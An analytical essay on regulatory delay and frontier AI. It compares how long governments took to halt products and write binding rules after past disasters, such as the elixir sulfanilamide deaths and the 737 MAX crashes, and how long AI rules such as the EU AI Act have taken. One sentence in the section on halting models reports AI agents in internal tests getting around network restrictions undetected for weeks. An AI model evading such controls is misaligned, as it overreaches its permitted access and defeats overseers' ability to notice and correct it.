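# Regulatory Delay and the Pace of Frontier AI Releases

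## The argument and the two speeds it compares

Governments have mostly written binding rules for dangerous technologies after something went wrong, and writing them has usually taken months or years. The companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at release) now release new ones every few months. Some people compare these speeds and conclude that rules written after an AI disaster would come too late. Others reply that a government can stop a product well before it finishes writing rules for it, or that enforcement could be unusually quick because frontier AI depends on so few firms.

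Spelled out, the argument looks like this:

1. After a disaster, binding rules take months to years to come into force.
2. Developers release new frontier models every few months.
3. Capability compounds between releases, so the models in use when the rules arrive are much stronger than the ones lawmakers had in mind.
4. Only binding rules would control the danger.
5. So control arrives too late.

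Researchers can measure the lags, the releases and the growth in capability, but measurement alone can't settle the premise that only binding rules would control the danger, because it is partly a claim about what "control" means. Much of the disagreement is about this premise.

The argument also has a gap between its premises and its conclusion, because it doesn't define "too late". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem and step in "while intervention can still alter the outcome". By that definition, a rule is late if nobody can any longer prevent or undo the harm, not merely because newer models have shipped in the meantime. None of the premises establishes when that point comes, so the argument needs another premise, that the danger becomes irreversible before rules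 arrive.

### The pacing problem

The idea that law trails technology is much older than today's AI models. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for technology moving faster than the institutions meant to govern it. He explained this to ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). He had already set out the idea at length in the introductory chapter of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), where he identified two problems.

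One problem is that lawmakers write laws as if circumstances won't change. In 1990 the US Congress set graduated requirements for states with smoggy air and tied them to the ozone standard at the time, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and the way of measuring it. The graduated requirements no longer made sense, and years of litigation and piecemeal fixes followed.

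The argument's other claim is that legal institutions have slowed down. Legislatures rarely take up a given issue, often do so only when a crisis forces them to, and may not return to it for decades. US agencies have to produce more and more analysis before a rule can survive a court challenge, a trend lawyers call ossification. Courts follow precedent, and a single case can run for years. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled on Microsoft conduct that was six years old and expressed concern that the market had since changed.

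This is good evidence that law can be slow, but weak evidence of how slow. Marchant relies on anecdotes and many quotations from worried experts, and he concedes that scholars dispute how far ossification has gone. He measures technological speed by counts of patents, transistors and gene sequences, which don't measure danger. He also accepts that waiting is sometimes right, since an early rule can lock in the wrong technology. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of specialists on European AI governance, one expert called the claim that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true".

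Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the current version of the argument in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce. They write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their example, which resembles the ozone case, is that some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute (computing power). Developers have since learned to get better results by using more compute when a model answers a question, so a threshold on training compute may miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

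### Why not write the rules first?

If rules written after a disaster come too late, the obvious answer is to write them before one. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out the standard objection in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can still steer a new technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later it knows enough, but by then control has "become costly and slow", in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

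Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. That power declines through what Collingridge called entrenchment, as other technologies come to depend on the new one until its course is hard to change. Liebert and Schmidt also point out that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This is a difficulty for frontier AI, because a model released last month is new but fits into businesses and habits that already exist.

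Bengio and colleagues call nearly the same problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. The European Union acted early with its 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which contained no definition of general-purpose AI, as Tekla Emborg recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). Negotiators were still fighting over the most capable models in the final weeks. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, concludes from this that precaution is a treacherous basis for regulating AI.

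Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite it far more often than they engage with his answers to it. Collingridge wanted decisions whose mistakes people could detect and correct, and he wanted societies to keep several technical options open rather than depend on one. Applied to AI, his advice favours rules that regulators can revise easily and products that users could do without for a while. It also weakens the inference from "we cannot foresee the harm" to "we cannot prepare", because a government can establish the power to stop a model without knowing what the model will do wrong.

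### What the replies deny

That power is the basis of the halt reply, the argument that control doesn't have to wait for binding rules. A regulator can stop a frontier model without a finished rulebook, and an order in June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline. If the reply is right, how long rulemaking takes matters much less, because the dangerous product is off the market while officials write the rules.

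How much less depends on what the halt covers. A deployment halt withdraws a model from its users, but it need not stop the developer from training a successor or using the model internally. Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. No one can recall an open-weight model, because its developer has published its numerical parameters and anyone with enough compute can run it. A halt also depends on someone noticing the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July, so an order that takes hours to issue would not have helped in June.

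The compute reply is an objection to the premise that binding rules must be slow, not to the need for them. Few firms control the advanced chips and data centres that frontier AI needs, so a government would have few firms to deal with. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that revisits Collingridge's dilemma, offers some support from older industries. Nuclear power and civil aviation are both complex and hard to analyse in advance, yet by the article's account both have good safety records. One reason it gives is that competent organisations run the relatively few, or at least highly standardised, facilities where the risks arise.

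But the article gives two other reasons: engineers could build in layers of backup, and almost nobody opposed strict control in principle. Frontier AI does not obviously have either advantage, and Emborg describes industry players lobbying to keep the most general models out of the EU's Act. The article itself lists artificial intelligence among the hard cases, as a loose bundle of capabilities with no clear boundary for a rule to follow. The compute reply in effect relies on chips and data centres to provide that boundary. Collingridge would have seen a drawback in this, since he thought a few very large, capital-intensive units left a society with fewer options than many small ones. Concentrating AI in a few large facilities makes it easy for regulators to reach, but could also make it expensive to switch off.

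A legal counterargument, less common in debates about AI disasters, is that binding rules already exist. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general law of torts, contract and crime governs new technologies as well as it governed old ones, and that legislators who rush to add special rules usually make things worse. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), who counted 684 federal AI documents in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, similarly caution that general laws may regulate a sector that few of those documents cover. The argument is strong for ordinary harms but weaker for a catastrophe, where damages paid afterwards may help no one. Bengio and colleagues add that courts may struggle to trace an AI system's harm to a particular design choice or company.

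One can also dispute that the pace of releases is fixed. Verfassungsblog says that either faster oversight or slower technology could close the gap, and suggests that lawmakers explore an emergency brake on highly capable AI. Marchant thought it highly unlikely that any technology with large economic or military value would be slowed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must improve its most capable systems more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who report this, stress that each company can slow itself but not the others.

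### Four kinds of delay

People on both sides of this dispute often use "delay" for four different periods. All four start at a triggering event, such as a disaster or the appearance of a new capability.

- **Time to halt** ends with an order or decision that stops use of the product.
- **Time to statute** ends when a legislature enacts a law in response.
- **Time to binding rule**, or regulatory lag, ends when a binding rule is in force.
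- **Time to compliance** ends when the companies actually do what the rule requires.

They need not come in that order. An agency can issue a binding rule under an old statute, and companies sometimes change their conduct before they are required to. The gaps between them can also be long. California adopted a zero-emission vehicle mandate in 1990 with a first deadline in model year 1998, then repeatedly postponed and revised it (Marchant 2011). People can therefore accurately describe government as quick or slow in the same event, depending on whether they measure the time to a halt or to compliance.

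The compute reply applies more to some of these delays than to others. Having few firms to reach should shorten the time between a rule and compliance with it, but it does little to speed up a legislature.

None of the four captures the delay before anyone recognises that a triggering event has happened. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article about AI in robots and other machines, treats this "observational" lag as separate from the institutional one and proposes tracking it by how long reports take to arrive. A plane crash is a public event, but a new capability that appears in a company's test environment may not be known outside the company.

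### Two formulas

Two simple calculations turn a delay into something that sounds alarming. The numbers here are invented and round.

*Releases passed = lag ÷ release interval*

The release interval is the time between one frontier model and the next. With a lag of 18 months and a new model every 3 months, six models (18 ÷ 3) come out before the rule takes effect.

*Capability growth = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)*

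The doubling time is how long some measure of capability takes to double. Over the same 18-month lag, a measure with a doubling time of 6 months doubles three times, so it grows 8-fold (2³).

Now suppose a single disaster leads to a halt after 3 days, a statute after 9 months, a rule in force after 18 months and compliance after 30. The answers depend heavily on which delay goes into the formula:

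| Delay | Length (invented) | Releases passed | Capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | 3 days | 0 | 1.01-fold |
| Time to statute | 9 months | 3 | 2.8-fold |
| Time to binding rule | 18 months | 6 | 8-fold |
| Time to compliance | 30 months | 10 | 32-fold |

The count of releases is the less informative of the two results. If developers released a model every month and capability still doubled every 6 months, 18 months would bring 18 models instead of 6, but capability would still grow 8-fold, in smaller steps. The count also depends on which developers are included. If four developers each release one model a year, evenly spaced, the interval between releases is 3 months for the industry and 12 for each developer. New models alone also do not make a rule obsolete. A rule that covers any model above some level of risk may fit the sixth new model as well as the first, whereas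 one that names a particular technique may fail to cover even the first.

Growth in capability is closer to what people fear, but the estimate is sensitive to the doubling time. If capability doubles every 4 months instead of every 6, the 8-fold growth becomes about 23-fold, and if it doubles every 9 months, the growth is 4-fold. This is also growth in a test score or something like one, and Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release test performance does not reliably predict what a system will do or what risk it will pose in real use.

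Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out most of what makes a model dangerous, including who can use it, what safeguards it has, and how well prepared its likely victims are. Danger may also rise in steps, so that a small gain in capability lets one model help with a terrible task, while a much weaker model still can't help after growing 8-fold. The argument starts from a disaster that has already happened, so at least one model was dangerous enough on the first day. If that model stays in use for the 18 months officials spend writing the rule, it can do the same harm again without becoming more capable.

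## How long binding rules took after past disasters

The delay between a disaster and binding rules varies widely. US officials put new drilling rules into force within six months of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Congress ordered new rules, one of which took effect more than five years after the second crash. Some manufacturers have until 2027 to comply with it.

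The table gives dates for six disasters often cited in arguments about regulation. The figures in brackets are times measured from the event, rounded to the nearest month unless given in days.

| Event | Halt | Statute | Binding rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine: first reports of deaths, 11 October 1937 | Recall and seizures from about 14 October 1937 (3 days) | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 25 June 1938 (8 months) | New-drug section of the Act, 25 June 1938 (8 months) |
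| Bhopal gas leak, India: 3 December 1984 | Plant closed for good after a brief restart under official supervision, from 16 December 1984, to use up its remaining methyl isocyanate | Environment (Protection) Act, 23 May 1986 (18 months) | Hazardous chemicals rules, 27 November 1989 (60 months) |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill: 24 March 1989 | None for single-hull tankers | Oil Pollution Act, 18 August 1990 (17 months) | Double-hull requirement for new tankers, in the Act itself (17 months) |
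| Colgan Air 3407 crash: 12 February 2009 | None for the aircraft type | Airline Safety and FAA Extension Act, 1 August 2010 (18 months) | Pilot qualification rule, 15 July 2013 (53 months) |
| Deepwater Horizon explosion: 20 April 2010 | Suspension of deepwater drilling, 28 May 2010 (38 days) | No drilling-safety statute | Emergency drilling safety rule, 14 October 2010 (6 months) |
| Boeing 737 MAX, second crash: 10 March 2019 | US grounding, 13 March 2019 (3 days) | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, 27 December 2020 (22 months) | Directive on the aircraft's design, 20 November 2020 (20 months); safety management rule, 28 May 2024 (63 months) |

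Apart from the 1938 drug law, each statute took 17 to 22 months, while the rules took 6 to 63. Much of the variation among the rules seems to come from who had to write them. Congress put the double-hull requirement into the Oil Pollution Act, so no agency had to write it afterwards. US agencies issued the 2010 drilling rule and the 737 MAX design directive under powers they already had. The slowest rules, at 53, 60 and 63 months, all followed a statute that left the details to officials, so the wait for the rule began only once the law had passed. Seven rules are too few to prove much.

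The length of the delay also depends on which rule one counts. The Interior Department issued its 2010 drilling rule without asking for public comment, as the law allows in urgent cases. Its fuller rule on controlling oil wells took effect in July 2016, 75 months after the explosion. The Colgan Air crash also led to several rules. Besides new pilot qualifications, the 2010 statute required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to make airlines adopt safety management systems, formal processes for finding and reducing hazards. According to FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), the agency issued that requirement in 2015, about six years after the crash.

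The delay also varied by country. The Bhopal leak, from a pesticide plant part-owned by the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people in India. It led to a US law in October 1986, 22 months after the leak, that made companies disclose the hazardous chemicals they held. The Indian statute took 18 months.

Compliance can come long after a rule is adopted. The Oil Pollution Act let owners of existing single-hull tankers retire them gradually, and the last exemptions expired on 1 January 2015, nearly 26 years after the Exxon Valdez spill.

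### The 737 MAX

The delays differ most clearly in the case of the 737 MAX. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA didn't ground the aircraft, but nine days after the crash it ordered airlines to revise their flight manuals to tell pilots what to do if the horizontal stabiliser moved when it shouldn't. This binding rule came quickly, but it did not prevent the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX on 10 March 2019, which killed 157 people.

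The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites new information from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking data, which pointed to similarities between the two flights and to "the possibility of a shared cause". The agency could act on that possibility without establishing the cause. It also didn't have to write a rule first, because an existing statute let its head issue immediately effective orders in an emergency. Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again.

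The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is usually said to have taken three days, counted from the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019. Counted from the Lion Air crash in October 2018, it took 135 days. The longer count is arguably fairer because the fault was already there in October, although investigators then had only one accident and could not yet see a pattern. If a regulator waits for a pattern before stopping a product, that wait should count as part of its response time.

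The grounding then lasted 20 months, the longest of any jetliner in US history, according to Bloomberg (Levin, 2020). FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the steps involved. Regulators and review panels identified seven safety issues, and Boeing submitted new software that relied on two flight control computers at once. Airline crews tried out the changes in December 2019, certification flights followed at the end of June 2020, and tests of how the software handled failures ran until August. The public could comment on the proposed design changes until 21 September. Boeing submitted its final design documents on 16 October, and the FAA approved the design on 17 November.

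The next day the agency lifted the grounding and issued an airworthiness directive, a binding rule that requires operators to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft. FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) explains that once the directive was published in the Federal Register, the emergency order was no longer needed for the existing US fleet. The emergency order had kept the aircraft on the ground until the rule was ready, and the rule required operators to make the fixes before flying them again.

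This case strongly supports the halt reply. The regulatory lag was 20 months, but no US airline flew passengers on a 737 MAX during that time. The lag was expensive (Boeing's shares lost half their value between the second crash and the eve of the clearance, by Levin's account), but it did not expose travellers to the same fault. Boeing built more of the aircraft during the grounding, and the FAA had to inspect each one built since March 2019 before it could enter service.

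House members introduced a reform bill, the *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act* (2020), on 29 September 2020, more than 18 months after the second crash. A reform statute became law on 27 December, 39 days after the FAA had cleared the aircraft to fly. The statute went beyond the directive, which made one aircraft safe to fly. It required major changes in how the FAA certifies large aircraft in general, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describes.

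One of those changes extended safety management systems from airlines to companies that both design and build aircraft. The FAA's rule took effect 41 months after the statute. It gave existing manufacturers up to 36 more months, until May 2027, to put their systems in place. That deadline is more than eight years after the second crash. By October 2023, before the rule took effect, 30 design and manufacturing firms had joined the FAA's voluntary programme, but the FAA had accepted the completed systems of only five.

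So the lag after the same disaster can be measured as 3 days, 20 months, 22 months, 63 months or more than eight years. The 20-month figure is probably the best for the argument about AI, because that period ends with a binding rule that dealt with the specific danger.

### A bill written before the disaster

The 1938 drug law took about half as long as the next-fastest statute in the table. The usual explanation is that Congress already had a bill.

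In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the response. The American Medical Association heard of deaths on 11 October and issued public warnings. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of them on 14 October and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to search for the drug. They checked thousands of sales slips and tracked down about 200 salesmen. Officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons of the mixture.

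In 1937, selling a toxic drug was not illegal. FDA could seize Massengill's product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. Had the company called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, FDA would have had no authority to ensure its recovery. The 737 MAX order, by contrast, rested on an emergency power that Congress had written for the purpose. Courts can also undo a halt. In June 2010 a federal judge blocked the suspension of deepwater drilling less than four weeks after it began, and the Interior Department had to issue a new one in July.

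The bill had been in Congress since 12 June 1933, 52 months before the deaths. Members had argued over which agency should police advertising, how often officials could seize the same product, and how far judges could review regulators' decisions. The Senate had passed a version in March 1937, but the House had not acted. FDA's *Part II*, an official history of the 1938 act, credits the public outcry with pushing the bill through. It became law eight months after the deaths and 60 months after its first draft. India's chemical rules also took 60 months after Bhopal.

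The main lesson of the elixir was that companies should have to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it, but the bill that Congress had been debating contained no such requirement. The disaster might well have happened even if an earlier version had become law. After the deaths, members wrote new bills on this point, and the House added one of them to the pending bill. The older draft gave the new section definitions, penalties and enforcement powers, and it was already before Congress. This is encouraging for anyone preparing for an AI disaster, because the 1933 bill proved useful even though its drafters hadn't foreseen the elixir.

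Congress also brought the urgent part into force first. The U.S. Code (1995) shows that the section on new drugs applied from the day President Roosevelt signed the act. Most of the rest took effect a year later. Congress later postponed some labelling and other provisions to January 1940, and allowed a further delay to July 1940 for certain stocks of existing labels and containers.

Nobody can say with much confidence how much time the draft saved. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, a talk about the act published by the Food and Drug Law Institute, calls it difficult to know whether the law would have passed at all without public support. Ballentine points out that the Drug Amendments of 1962 were also a pending bill when the sedative thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. They became law in October 1962, a little over ten months after the German manufacturer withdrew the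 drug.

The Oil Pollution Act fits the pattern less well. Congress had been debating oil spill liability bills since the 1970s, but still took 17 months to pass the Act after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. A draft bill probably helps most when the disaster also resolves the disagreement that was delaying the bill. Even in 1938, the outcry didn't settle every dispute. Apple growers, who disliked official limits on pesticide residues, kept the fight over judicial review going until June.

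### How long ordinary rules take

Famous disasters are unrepresentative, so counts of ordinary rulemakings are useful too. Two sets of American figures appear to contradict each other.

The longer times come from a study of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports that OSHA took between 15 months and 19 years to develop and issue standards between 1981 and 2010, and more than 7 years on average. OSHA issued 47 standards in the 1980s and 1990s and only 11 after that, according to figures quoted in *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*, an account by the law firm Littler of a hearing on GAO's findings. Experts and officials told GAO that the causes included extra procedural requirements,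 shifting priorities and a demanding standard of review in the courts.

Even this average may underestimate how long a new standard will take, because it leaves out standards that OSHA had not finished when the data ended. One of these was a standard on silica dust. At the 2012 hearing, Senator Tom Harkin complained that it had been in development since 1974, and OSHA did not complete it until 2016.

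OSHA could in principle have moved faster by issuing emergency temporary standards, but as of 2012 it had not issued one since 1983 because it had trouble gathering the evidence the statute requires (GAO findings, reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards*, 2012). An emergency power is much less useful when officials must first prove the danger thoroughly. The FAA, by contrast, needed only "the possibility of a shared cause" to treat the 737 MAX as an emergency.

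The faster figures come from *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012), which examined whether US rulemaking has ossified as much as Marchant and many other legal scholars believe. It studied Department of the Interior rules from 1950 to 1990, comparing the supposedly ossified years with earlier ones. These were notice-and-comment rules, for which an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final version. The paper found that the evidence of serious or widespread ossification was mixed at best and fairly weak overall, and that agencies could still issue large numbers of rules relatively quickly.

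They had also looked beyond one department. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, covered all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. The Regulatory Review's *Scholars laud rulemaking's efficiency* summarises their cross-agency figures:

- The median rule took 12 months from announced draft to completion, and the mean was 18 months.
- Among the rules important enough for the White House budget office to review, half took a year or less and about three-quarters took less than 30 months.
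- Roughly 10% of rules took more than three years.

In 1992, Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong analysed 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules and also found barely any meaningful link between White House review and how long a rule took, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012).

A median of one year and an average of seven can both be right, partly because OSHA is unusually slow. The auditors found that its process took about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012). A Cato Institute article also rejects the idea of government-wide ossification. It gives a median of 13 months for rules in general but an average of a decade for four OSHA rules.

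The bigger difference is that GAO included the time OSHA spent developing a standard, while the Yackees' figures start when the agency publishes its draft, after much of the work is done. For example, the FAA proposed its safety management rule for aircraft manufacturers in January 2023 and published the final version in April 2024, about 15 months later, which is fairly ordinary by the Yackees' measure. But by the time the rule took effect, 41 months had passed since the statute and 63 since the second crash.

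Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, disputes the optimistic reading in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center. He challenges the Yackees' choice of data, time periods and standard for what counts as too long. Pierce would rather judge slowness by asking people who know what each agency is supposed to achieve, many of whom consider it a serious problem. That is a reasonable test of whether delay does harm, although it relies on the same kind of expert complaint that the Yackees wanted to check against data. A count of published drafts also omits rules that agencies never proposed because the process looked too burdensome. If those were the hardest rules, the count would make rulemaking look quicker than it is.

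Neither body of work measures the time from the day of a disaster, which is the relevant starting point here. OSHA's standards mostly deal with long-standing hazards such as dust and chemicals, where no single event forces the agency to begin. The figures still suggest that part of the delay is less fixed than it seems. Once an agency has legal authority and a finished draft, it normally takes about a year to issue a final rule, and the Interior Department completed the whole process within six months of Deepwater Horizon. Most of the longest lags in the table built up earlier, while legislators argued and officials worked out what to propose.

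### The disasters that are missing

People remember the elixir because it changed the law. Other drugs of the period did terrible harm without changing it. In 1937 the head of the FDA listed several of them, in remarks that Ballentine quotes. Dinitrophenol had killed and blinded people some years before and was still doing so. Cinchophen, a painkiller, had caused fatal liver damage, and thyroid and radium preparations had poisoned patients. The lag between dinitrophenol's first harms and a change in the law was already years long, and it ended only after the elixir caused a bigger scandal.

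Leaving out such cases makes governments look faster than they are. The six in the table probably share this bias, since outrage on that scale helps move a legislature to act. But a list of famous disasters also makes governments look slower, because it misses the smaller problems that regulators often fix with recalls and safety directives few people outside the industry remember. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, so the lags in the table are better read as examples than as an estimate of the average.

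It is also easy to overstate a disaster's role in producing a rule. Scholars commonly claim that new regulatory statutes follow tragedies, according to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007). But the 737 MAX crashes, for example, do not fully explain the safety management rule. FAA also cites accident investigators' recommendations and an international standard, and it extended the rule to charter and air tour operators, which the statute had not required. FAA might have issued some version of the rule without the crashes.

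The start date is uncertain for some disasters too. Carpenter and Sin group sudden events such as Bhopal with harms that emerged slowly, such as the birth defects from thalidomide. A plane crash happens on a known date, but researchers timing the response to thalidomide could start with the first injured child, the first doctor to suspect the drug or the first public warning. Each choice would give a different lag.

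These cases show how long Congress and the agencies took to act. The hardest problem in applying them to frontier AI is that none of the products changed much while officials were working. The 737 MAX returned to service as the same aircraft the FAA had grounded, with new software and other fixes, so the agency could name the 737-8 and 737-9 in its directive and know that it had covered the danger. Developers of frontier models may move on to several new models in 20 months, so a directive about one named model could be useless by the time it was issued.

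Quick replacement could sometimes help the regulator, though. The Oil Pollution Act took decades to cover the whole fleet mainly because tankers last for decades and Congress wasn't willing to scrap them all at once. If AI companies replace their models every few months, a rule that applies only to new models could cover most of what people use within a year, except older models that users keep running on their own computers.

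## How long AI rules have taken so far

China had binding rules for chatbots in force within nine months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The European Union took 32 months, and the United States still has no federal safety statute for frontier models. None of these periods began with a disaster, so they aren't directly comparable with the regulatory delays after Bhopal or the 737 MAX crashes.

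### Counting from a new capability

A study published online in 2026 attempts to time AI rules systematically. It tracks six capability milestones in language models, self-driving vehicles and protein prediction across the US, the UK, the EU and China, and looks for three dates in each case. T0 is when a developer announces the capability, T1 is when a government first formally recognises it, and T2 is when the first binding rule on it takes effect. The recognition lag is T1 − T0, the response lag is T2 − T1, and the total lag is T2 − T0.

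In China, the time from release to a binding rule was 8.5 months for ChatGPT and 5.0 months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Governments often recognised a new capability quickly, and most of the delay came between recognition and a binding rule.

The analysis gives two sets of medians. In one, China's median is 10.2 months and the EU's is between 32.1 and 62.2 months, which makes China three to six times as fast. In the other, which collapses the milestones together, China's median is 31 months and the EU's is at least 62 months, which makes China about twice as fast. China was faster in both versions, and it was the fastest on every milestone where a comparison is possible.

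The US and the UK have no median lag because fewer than half of their lags had ended by 31 December 2025, when the data stop. The unfinished lags are right-censored, meaning that only their minimum length is known. California's SB 53, which makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, took effect on 1 January 2026, one day after the data end. Counting it would end the American lag for ChatGPT at 37 months, though only for one state.

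Six milestones in four jurisdictions make only 24 cases, and those cases aren't independent of each other. China's figures for ChatGPT and GPT-4 both run to the same date, 15 August 2023, when its measures on generative AI took effect. The EU's 32.1 months matches the time from ChatGPT's launch to 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. OpenAI published GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, about 62 months before that date, so both ends of the EU range probably come from the same law. When one law covers several generations of a technology, the newest always seems to have got the quickest response. According to the analysis, the apparent speed-up for later milestones is likely an artefact of this.

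The recognition dates are debatable too. The analysis counts the EU's April 2021 proposal as recognising ChatGPT 19 months before its release and GPT-4 23 months before. But the proposal anticipated only AI in general, and legislators still had to write the part that covers general-purpose models.

A bigger problem is that a long lag can reflect either slow governments or a decision not to regulate. By the end of 2025, about five years after Google DeepMind announced its protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, no jurisdiction had a binding rule on it or similar tools. Governments may have decided that a useful scientific tool didn't need one. The US and the UK deliberately relied on voluntary commitments for much of this period, and a method that scores them as "not finished yet" assumes that they were trying to pass binding rules.

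AI's timelines are also short by historical standards, according to the analysis. Federal regulation of American aviation came 23 years after the first flight, and the Federal Communications Commission was created 58 years after the first telephone patent. But those counts start at the invention, while the AI counts start at milestones reached decades after AI research began. Counting from the 1950s would make AI regulation look at least as slow as telephone regulation.

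The date of a first rule also does not show whether the rule lasted. In October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT appeared, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report to the government. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Existing rules and powers help explain why some regulators moved faster than others. China could regulate generative AI quickly partly because it had already written narrow rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Italy's privacy regulator used data protection law to restrict ChatGPT about four months after its launch, while the AI Act was still being negotiated. The older record fits this explanation well, since US agencies wrote their fastest rules after disasters, under powers they already had.

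In the same analysis, regulatory events of any kind rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's launch to 1.00 a month afterwards. No AI disaster caused the rise, and press coverage was unusually positive at the time. Public attention may have been enough, although the statistical tests couldn't establish whether attention drove the new rules or merely grew alongside them. Either way, it seems too simple to assume that AI rules only follow disasters.

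### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out while the Council and Parliament were still working on the text, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter sets basic transparency duties for all such models and extra requirements for those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

| Step | Date | Since the proposal | Since ChatGPT's launch |
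|---|---|---|---|
| Political agreement on the Act | 8 December 2023 | 32 months | 12 months |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 months | 20 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 51 months | 32 months |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 months | 44 months |
| First postponed duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 79 months | 60 months |
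| Remaining duties for high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 | 87 months | 68 months |

The EU took either one year or nearly four to respond to ChatGPT, depending on the endpoint used. Within about 12 months of ChatGPT's release, legislators agreed on rules for a kind of product that the original bill had barely considered. That was faster than most of the American statutes that followed disasters, although the EU already had a bill in progress to which it could add the rules.

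Most of the remaining delay was deliberate. Lawmakers gave companies a year after the Act entered into force to prepare for the general-purpose duties, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Companies with models already on the market in August 2025 got until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. These periods reflect how much notice the EU wanted to give, so they are poor evidence of how fast it could act in an emergency.

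From August 2025 to August 2026, developers had binding duties that the Commission couldn't yet punish them for breaking. It can now fine them, and it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and impose a fine if the developer refuses. The Act's power to halt a model took 44 months to arrive, but that was a one-off delay, because the next response doesn't have to wait for a new statute. This supports the halt reply if the Commission is willing to use the power quickly, which can't be determined from the drafting history.

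The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems. These rules cover particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and most were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The duties now begin in December 2027 and August 2028.

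The amendment took about eight months from proposal to law, compared with 39 for the Act, so the EU can evidently legislate on AI in under a year when its institutions agree and a deadline is approaching. Its ban on "nudification" apps began to apply in December 2026, only four months after the amendment became law. The postponement is weak evidence about frontier AI in particular, since the duties for general-purpose models kept their dates. It mainly shows that a regulatory lag can grow after a law has passed, which a forecast made on the day of enactment would miss.

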